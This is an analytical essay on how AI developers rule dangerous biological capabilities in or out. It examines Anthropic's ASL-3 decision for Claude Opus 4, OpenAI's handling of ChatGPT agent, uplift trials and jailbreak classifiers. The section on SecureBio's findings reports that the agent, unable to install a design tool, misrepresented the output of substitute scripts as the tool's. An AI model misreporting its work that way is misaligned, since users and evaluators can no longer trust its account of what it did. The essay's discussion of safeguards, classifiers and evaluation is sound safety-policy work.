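# Ruling dangerous AI capabilities out or in: who bears the burden of proof

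## What it means to rule a dangerous capability out or in

Before releasing a new AI model, large developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Ruling out such a capability means showing with adequate confidence that the model falls short of a level of dangerous ability set in advance, and ruling it in means showing with adequate confidence that the model has reached that level. Test results often support neither conclusion, and a developer or regulator must then decide what to do with a model that may be dangerous.

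Suppose a model attempts the kind of long planning exercise that a would-be weapon maker would have to complete. A score of 10 per cent would mean the model was no use to such a person, and a score of 95 per cent would be alarming. The model scores 65 per cent. The biologists who wrote the exercise disagree about what that score means, and a better experiment would take months. A developer whose rule is to apply extra protections unless it has ruled the capability out will release the model with those protections, while a developer whose rule is to leave a model unrestricted until somebody has shown the capability will release it without them. The outcome depends on the default, which is how a developer or regulator treats a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

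Several major developers released models in 2025 with additional protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries. The review also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk making useless rules if they act before the evidence is in and acting only after the harm has occurred if they wait for it.

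### The developers' vocabulary

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set one in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a threshold concerns what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to come to harm. A threshold cannot settle an argument about test scores if people can still move it after seeing them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to test design, recommends that developers agree on thresholds while designing the tests rather than debate them during the evaluation.

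A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. Most have an if-then form: if a model reaches a specified capability level, the company will take specified measures. This form does not cover cases where nobody can tell whether a model has reached that level.

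Safeguards are measures against the misuse or theft of a model. They include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without any filters. In 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models, and ASL-3 added stronger protection, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons misuse and at theft by non-state attackers. Stronger safeguards also have a downside, because restrictions on dangerous biology can hamper legitimate research, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

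Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other available tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42 per cent, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times. A written plan is a weak stand-in for acquiring a weapon, because it leaves out laboratory skill and access to materials. Uplift also depends on which tools the model is compared with. Anthropic measured success against the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's framework uses those of 2021.

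Elicitation means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) to bring out the most a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed when given them. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A model's failure on a test is therefore evidence that it lacks a capability only to the extent that the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would. For this reason, Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training and to considering what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning and expert prompting.

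### Burden, standard, default and judge

People who argue over whether a developer should "prove its model safe" may be disagreeing about who bears the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be, who decides whether it is strong enough, or what happens if it isn't.

The term "burden of proof" comes from law. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats it as a rule that assigns the task of presenting evidence, so a plaintiff who bears the burden loses if no evidence appears. Prakken and Sartor, in *A logical analysis of burdens of proof*, distinguish this burden of production from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when the evidence is balanced. In the debate over AI models, the same party usually bears both, so whoever has the burden of proof must produce enough evidence and loses if it is inconclusive. A duty to test is weaker than a burden of proof. A law could require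 a developer to run tests and publish the scores, but still let it release the model without restrictions if the scores are inconclusive.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Criminal courts require stronger evidence than civil courts, and the standard for judging AI capabilities can vary in the same way. Anthropic's policy called for "strong evidence" that a model lacked the relevant skills and a compelling case that the company had not overlooked a serious route to harm. Two people can agree that the developer bears the burden of proof but disagree about whether, for example, three days of probing by biosecurity experts is enough to meet it.

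Published frameworks differ in their defaults. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed the threshold whenever the company could not make the required showing. Amazon's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, commits the company to safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that wording requires safeguards only after the crossing is proven. Law sets defaults through rebuttable presumptions, which treat something as true until the affected party disproves it. A default determines who must prove their case but not how much proof is enough, so a restrictive default with a weak standard of proof may let nearly everything through.

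A restrictive default is weaker when the party it restricts can decide that the question is settled. At Anthropic in 2025, one team tested the model and wrote a report, another criticised it, and the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The company therefore bore the burden of proof and also decided whether it had met it, which a court would not allow a litigant to do. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

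### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and two cutoffs

In the same system card, Anthropic divided most of its tests into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. Testers give the model a task easier than the dangerous one, and if it fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, testers use a rule-in evaluation. The model must succeed consistently at tasks much closer to the real danger, and testing typically involves human uplift trials, which are harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

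Outside biology, for example, one threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. To rule this out, the company considered it sufficient to show that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, because anything able to replace the researcher could presumably do them. If a model can do these tasks, the test no longer rules the capability out, but it does not show that the model can replace the researcher. A model that passes this test but fails a harder one meant to rule the capability in is in a zone of ambiguity, where the capability can be neither ruled out nor ruled in.

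Anthropic wrote that a model's failure on a rule-out test let it "confidently determine" that the model lacked the dangerous capability, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally cannot rule out specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's inference holds if the easier task being tested is necessary for the dangerous one and the testers elicited the model's best performance. Either condition can fail, and the scoring can also be unreliable. On a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic set its threshold for concern at matching or beating experts on more than 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, well below the threshold, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

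Some tests have one threshold for ruling a capability out and a higher one for ruling it in. Anthropic and three outside organisations built two long-form virology tasks in which a model, working with software tools, had to design the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. A score below 50 per cent counted towards ruling the capability out, and a score above 80 per cent counted towards ruling it in. A score in between called for more evaluation. These percentages are task scores, not probabilities that the model is dangerous.

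Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55 per cent on one task and 63.5 per cent on the other, both between the lower and upper cutoffs. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 per cent, which was above the upper cutoff, and 72 per cent, which was between the two. No single test settled either case, so for Sonnet 4 Anthropic looked at its other evidence. In the uplift trial, an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and 5 times or more was a significant additional risk, and Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 times. Outside experts also found the model about as capable as its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled the capability out and kept the model at ASL-2.

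That conclusion is defensible on the evidence as a whole, but Anthropic gave one odd reason for it, which was that Sonnet 4's virology scores remained below the rule-in threshold. A developer whose policy is to restrict a model unless it can rule out the capability needs to know whether the model is below the rule-out threshold, and on these two tasks Sonnet 4 was not. For Opus 4, Anthropic judged that the question remained open and released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution, treating it as having reached a threshold without finding that it had.

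### What the default changes

Combining the three possible results with the two defaults gives six cases.

| Result of testing | Default: restrict unless ruled out | Default: permit unless ruled in |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Baseline safeguards only | Baseline safeguards only |
| Ambiguous | Stronger safeguards | Baseline safeguards only |
| Ruled in | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

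The columns differ only in the ambiguous row, so a developer's choice of default matters only when tests don't give a clear answer. Requiring stronger evidence both to rule a capability out and to rule it in moves the two cutoffs further apart. More models then fall between them, and the default determines how those models are treated.

A developer could remove the middle zone by setting a single threshold, but choosing where to set it would have the same effect as choosing a default. A threshold of 50 per cent would require stronger safeguards for every virology score between 50 and 80, as a restrictive default would, while a threshold of 80 per cent would not require them for those scores.

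When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, a permissive default classes the model as below the threshold, which is a false negative if the model has reached it. A restrictive default classes the model as at or above the threshold, which is a false positive if it has not. Neither default prevents errors in the outer rows, such as clearing a model because testers elicited its capabilities poorly.

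A company may also restrict a model when its own rule doesn't require it to. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 forum post, argues that when it is very hard to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, developers tend to conclude that it hasn't, even when they act in good faith. The developer may still add protections, but at its own discretion and without a prior commitment. The post's example is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company judged to be below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but released with protective measures.

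In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026 under a revised policy, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" than it had in 2025, and more on an overall assessment of risk. It wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it still applied real-time filters to Mythos Preview.

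## Anthropic's rule and the Claude Opus 4 decision of May 2025

Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 and cleared Claude Sonnet 4 under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic replaced it with a third version in February 2026.

### From the first check to the final decision

Anthropic first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and so needed full testing. A model met that description if its automated test scores had risen as much as four times the training computation would raise them, or if six months had passed, in which better prompting, tools and fine-tuning could have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment. Any other model needed no further testing and in effect inherited its predecessor's clearance,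 so the default for small improvements was permissive.

When a model needed the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in the methods a moderately resourced group could use to improve it. This is harder than showing that the model is below the threshold on the day of the test. The company wanted the extra margin because a customer might later fine-tune the model, or someone might steal it and build on it. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

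Anthropic called this demonstration the "required showing" and divided it into four parts. The first covered threat models, which describe who might attack, by what route, which obstacles a model could help them overcome, and what harm would follow. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threats. It also had to argue that no threat it had left untested carried substantial risk, which is hard to prove because nobody has examined those routes to harm.

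Next, the tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic had to explain the results and check that a low score reflected the model and not a fault in the test. For elicitation, researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers had to try to get useful help from the model and fail. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Finally, the company had to make an informal forecast of how much the scores would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next full assessment.

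These forecasts replaced a fixed safety margin. An earlier version of the policy had called for a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In the same revision, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an argued case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An argued case can include evidence that nobody planned for, but no particular score decides the outcome, so more depends on the judgment of the people who review it.

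Staff presented that case in a capability report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. Before going ahead with a release, the two had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They did not need approval from either body.

If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would apply ASL-3 safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level. Anthropic then bore a second burden of proof, to show that the safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and most attempts to steal the weights. If it could not, it had to restrict the model's release and hold back the training of more capable models, though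 it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.

Anthropic had anticipated this position in footnote 9 of its policy, where it wrote that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". As an exception to the default, Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

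### Preparing before the results were in

Anthropic had started work on ASL-3 before it finished testing Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed at ASL-2 but did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons. After that release, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to get practice in improving them.

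Opus 4 was a fairly mild test of the rule because the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to hold back a finished model over inconclusive evidence. A developer without safeguards ready would find the same rule much harder to follow. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which describes a choice, but the policy left the company no choice if it could not rule out the dangerous capabilities.

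### The planning trial

The policy defined the biological threshold in terms of attackers with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist expertise. The planning trial simulated this on a smaller scale and lasted up to two days. Anthropic hired outside participants, and those who had Claude could also use its research tools and extended reasoning. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

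The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25 per cent on average (± 13 points). Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent (± 11), and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (± 13). Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the score with the model by the score without it, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The figure for Sonnet 3.7, from an earlier round, was 1.53. Although Opus 4 was below the lower threshold of 2.8, Anthropic still did not clear the model.

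Anthropic's stated reason was that the result was too close to the threshold, an uplift of 2.8. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25 per cent, so a model needed a score of 70 per cent to reach the threshold. Opus 4 fell seven points short and Sonnet 4 fell 28 points short. Seven points is well inside the margin of error on the scores. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.86, which is above the threshold.

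Besides a score below the threshold, the rule required Anthropic to argue that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold even after months of improvement in prompting and tools. A seven-point margin left little room for such improvement. The trial was only part of the case, and some of the other evidence was worse. However, every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, contained critical failures, which supported ruling the capability out.

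The problem with the upper bar, an uplift of 5, was that it may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique for the research group Epoch AI, that five times the 25 per cent scored without the model is 125 per cent. If 100 per cent was the highest possible score, a model that enabled everyone to write a perfect plan would have had an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave the upper bar as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. Ho and Berg guessed that this meant the gain divided by the score with the model. By that formula, 0.8 is the same bar as 5, because a rise from 25 to 125 is a gain of 100, and 100 divided by 125 is 0.8.

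With this control group, the trial could help rule the capability out, but no result could have ruled it in by the published bar. Under Anthropic's default the flaw did little harm, because a model could get stronger safeguards without reaching the upper bar. A developer that restricted only models above the upper bar would never have restricted one based on this trial, however capable the model was.

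### Results that pointed in different directions

Anthropic's other biological tests did not agree with one another. The table shows the main ones it used for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 or less | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
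| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Approaching it |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Completing the whole task | Failed | Failed |

Both models did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic distrusted the human grading, so the lower scores don't necessarily show a lack of progress. Opus 4 did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 on the long virology tasks.

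Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

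Anthropic considered the troubleshooting test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model was only 43.8 per cent. Both have a point, because the test could still be used to tell a better model from a worse one, but it could no longer help to rule anything out once every new model passed the bar.

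None of this showed that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. The model failed several of the tests, and the plans written with its help would not have worked without changes. A developer that required proof of danger before restricting a model could have used much of the same evidence to defend an unrestricted release. But Anthropic needed strong evidence that the model lacked the skills. A trial result near the threshold, a virology score above the rule-in threshold and specialists who saw increased risk could not provide it.

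### Clearing Sonnet 4 and ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic's case for clearing Sonnet 4 rested largely on the planning trial and on Deloitte's specialists, who found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. But the trial participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned further tests and did not expect them to change the decision.

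Much of this reasoning compares the new model with an earlier one. Sonnet 3.7 was acceptable under ASL-2, and Sonnet 4 was not much better. Anthropic recognised the weakness of such comparisons in its discussion of a creative biology test, where it warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. If each model in a long series were only slightly better than the last, every one could pass this kind of comparison.

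The biological threshold for ASL-4 was much higher. A model would reach it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. The policy demanded the same kind of showing as for ASL-3, and Anthropic concluded that both models were far below the threshold. The evidence was thin in places:

- A single expert spent two days probing versions of the models. Opus 4 gave some useful help in at least one place, but the expert found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.
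- In computational biology, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four of six tasks. On another task, half of the outputs from the two new models were above the lower bar, though some high scores on these tests came from looking up published answers.
- On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent, Sonnet 4 37 per cent and Sonnet 3.7 41 per cent. The test had no clear pass mark, and the specialists who wrote it expected human experts to score only about 10 per cent. Anthropic counted the result as weak evidence.

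It is still reasonable to find ASL-4 easier to rule out than ASL-3. If it is doubtful that a model can help a novice, it probably cannot raise a small team to the level of a state programme. This inference could be wrong, because experts can spot and correct a model's errors, and so can use help that would mislead a novice.

Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the policy's separate threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On one set of research tasks with a rule-out bar of 0.6, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both lower than Sonnet 3.7 at 0.440. Anthropic suggested that part of the drop might come from prompts it had tuned for the older model. The required showing was supposed to exclude poor elicitation of that sort. But both new models scored well below the bar, and none of the four researchers who tried Opus 4 on their own work thought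 it could replace a junior colleague.

### What ASL-3 changed in practice

The main addition for users was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. According to Anthropic, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader. The company aimed them at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It did not try to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up, because it reasoned that an attacker would need help with many steps over a long time.

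In a separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers to detect jailbreaks after the fact, because they were too slow to intervene in a live conversation. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to strengthen its defences within days or weeks of a discovery. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

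The new safeguards made little difference for most people. In a test with tens of thousands of prompts that broke Anthropic's rules, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 per cent without the safeguards and 98.76 per cent with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions by mistake and to moderately increase the cost of running the model.

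Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls. Employees now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and the permission expired automatically. The company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit would make them slower to copy and a thief easier to catch.

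Earlier that month, though, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The previous version of the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that large numbers of would-be attackers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak. That may be right, but a restrictive default protects people only as well as the safeguards it triggers, and Anthropic could redefine those safeguards shortly before it had to apply them.

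In September 2025, the classifiers still ran only on the Opus 4 family, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company had reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 measures if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

Ho and Berg examined the biological testing of eight AI developers and doubted that any of it provided strong evidence about amateurs making weapons. They argued that a poor benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous because a quiz leaves out most of what makes the real task difficult. Outsiders could not tell what most of the other tests had measured. Anthropic published more than its competitors, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, but it did not release the rubric for the planning trial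 or explain where its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous information out of circulation, but they did not think this explained all the gaps. They also noted that developers have a reason to test or report too little, since finding a dangerous capability brings extra work and delay.

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons often object that the tests barely covered manual laboratory skill or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought they could be overstated. Experts discussing synthetic viruses do not single out manual skill as the main barrier, and quite a few people already have access to suitable facilities.

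Anthropic had some laboratory evidence of its own from a 2024 pilot in which eight novices carried out basic biology procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to the company that manual skill might be less of a barrier than many had thought. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to give much support to either sceptics, who can cite the lack of uplift, or worried biologists, who can cite the novices' competence. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study.

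Despite these doubts, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. This is consistent with their doubts because the tests were too weak either to prove the danger or to rule it out. Under Anthropic's default, weak tests lead to more safeguards, so the company has a reason to build better tests if it wants to release models without those safeguards. Under the opposite default, a developer with weak tests can release its models without the extra safeguards.

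Supporters of the decision made a more general argument for basing protections on what a developer can rule out. People who manage serious risks usually treat a possible danger as real until they learn otherwise. Protections take time to build, so a company that waits for proof may not have them when it needs them, whereas it can switch off safeguards that prove unnecessary. On this view, the decision would not be a mistake even if Opus 4 turned out never to have needed ASL-3, and a company that never protects a model more than necessary is probably protecting its models too little.

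This is a good argument for the default, but it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to clear a model. Somebody can always think of an untested route to harm, so a developer that demanded certainty would never clear a model, and Anthropic plainly did not demand it for Sonnet 4.

### "Treated as" and "reached"

The release also started an argument on internet forums about whether treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold differs from determining that it has. In its first policy in 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Critics said it had now reached ASL-3 and broken the promise. One reader wondered whether the promise applied, since the company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

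Part of the confusion came from changes to the policy. Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. Afterwards it used the term only for safeguards, so strictly speaking there were no longer any ASL-3 models. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. Version 2.2 of the policy contained the capability thresholds that the company expected to require ASL-4, but for biological weapons it left the safeguards to a future update.

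Anthropic used "require" in two senses. In its announcement, it wrote that it had not determined whether the capabilities of Opus 4 "actually require" ASL-3, meaning whether the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. The policy's glossary, however, defined ASL-3 as the level required when the company cannot certify a model as suitable for ASL-2. By that definition, Opus 4 did require ASL-3, whatever its true abilities, because Anthropic could not yet certify it for ASL-2.

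The distinction made no difference to users or would-be thieves, since the policy required the same safeguards and follow-up assessment either way. It did affect what Anthropic was telling the public about the model's abilities. It also matters for any promise that depends on a model having "reached" a threshold, because a developer that leaves the question open can put off fulfilling it indefinitely while still applying every safeguard its policy requires.

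## How OpenAI and Google handle unproven capability

Two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4, OpenAI put extra safeguards on ChatGPT agent for much the same reason. Anthropic's policy required such safeguards once the company could not rule the capability out, but OpenAI's did not, so OpenAI had to decide how to handle inconclusive evidence.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering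 process itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI chooses beforehand. A score above it means that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies and expert probing. It relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

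This procedure has no explicit rule for cases where the slower evidence is also inconclusive. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to treat such a model as over the threshold. But its framework also did not require proof of danger before the company applied safeguards, whereas Amazon's did if read literally. The closest thing to a rule is that the panel may clear a model without further work if its automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. Read strictly, this means that a score above them requires further investigation.

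OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because attackers may later find better ways to use it. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company commits to preparing safeguards before it makes a formal finding, but not to using them.

The burden of proof is clearer once a model counts as High. The panel then recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague, and pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it could automate their work.

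Because so little is fixed in advance, the outcome depends heavily on who decides. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel's advice. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new version of its framework, did not reach High in any category. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, belonged to the same family as o3 but could also browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". The framework's wording left that choice to OpenAI. Readers can't tell from the phrase "definitive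 evidence" how much evidence there was, only that it fell short of a very high standard.

There was a fair amount of evidence about ChatGPT agent's capabilities, and it was mixed. In one test, models had to find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but scored below the median scientist, who got 42 per cent. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 scored 43 per cent, just above that median, but later lowered the figure after doing more to exclude answers the model could have found online.

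Another test covered tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench or from colleagues and seldom write down. Every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63 per cent, but none beat the experts' most common answers, which together scored 80 per cent. On a virology troubleshooting test, ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors, although even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the human average. Whether a model beats the experts on tests like these depends a good deal on which experts it is compared with. If beating most of them had been enough for a High rating, OpenAI should have restricted o3.

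SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. It found the agent about as capable as o3 on most tasks and better at combining many sources. On ten very hard questions requiring a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison favours the agent somewhat, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, the agent failed, as o3 had.

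The rest of SecureBio's findings are hard to add up:

- The agent did worse than o3 on two further sets of questions, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after one short burst of reasoning.
- It partly succeeded at a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading an established control, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as the tool's.
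- Two virologists who spent about ten hours with it found that it could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single conversation, which they thought made the path to harm clearer.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts use the model for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The model answered questions roughly as well as a specialist but was weaker at operating tools. The experts thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers moving from other fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Less experienced users would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for semi-experienced people.

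OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so these reviews are better evidence that the model was useful to biologists than that it had crossed the threshold. But the experts worried about a persistent novice with resources, and a few hours of testing could not show how far such a person would get.

### Small steps from "the cusp"

OpenAI's main argument for restricting the model was that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This argument did not depend on any one of the results above.

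Suppose a test can reliably detect only differences of ten points or more between two models, and each new model scores four points higher than the last. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will never find a clear improvement, even though the score rises by 20 points over five releases. Anthropic warned about this "frog-boiling effect" when it cleared Claude Sonnet 4. Finding that a new model is only slightly better than the old one supports clearing it if the old model was well below the threshold, but restricting it if the old model was almost there.

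The argument therefore depends on the claim that o3 and its related models were close to the High threshold. Yet OpenAI had cleared those models without any precautionary restriction. If they really were that close, a company that applied safeguards unless it could rule a capability out would probably have restricted them too. OpenAI's working rule seems to have been to apply High safeguards only when models were both near the threshold and improving. That is a reasonable point at which to start being cautious, but the reasoning can't identify which release crosses the threshold.

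Like Anthropic, OpenAI had its safeguards ready, having worked on biological and chemical risks for more than a year. One automated filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second checked whether each response was safe to show. In a deliberately difficult test, the second filter caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous material. It also planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

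### The study of novices

The system card also describes an experiment with novices in which ChatGPT agent made no significant difference. This result does not prove that the precaution was unnecessary.

OpenAI first tested the method on experienced testers with no biosafety background, then hired contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the product and then took two one-hour quizzes on making either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use search engines for both quizzes but ChatGPT agent for only one.

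| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

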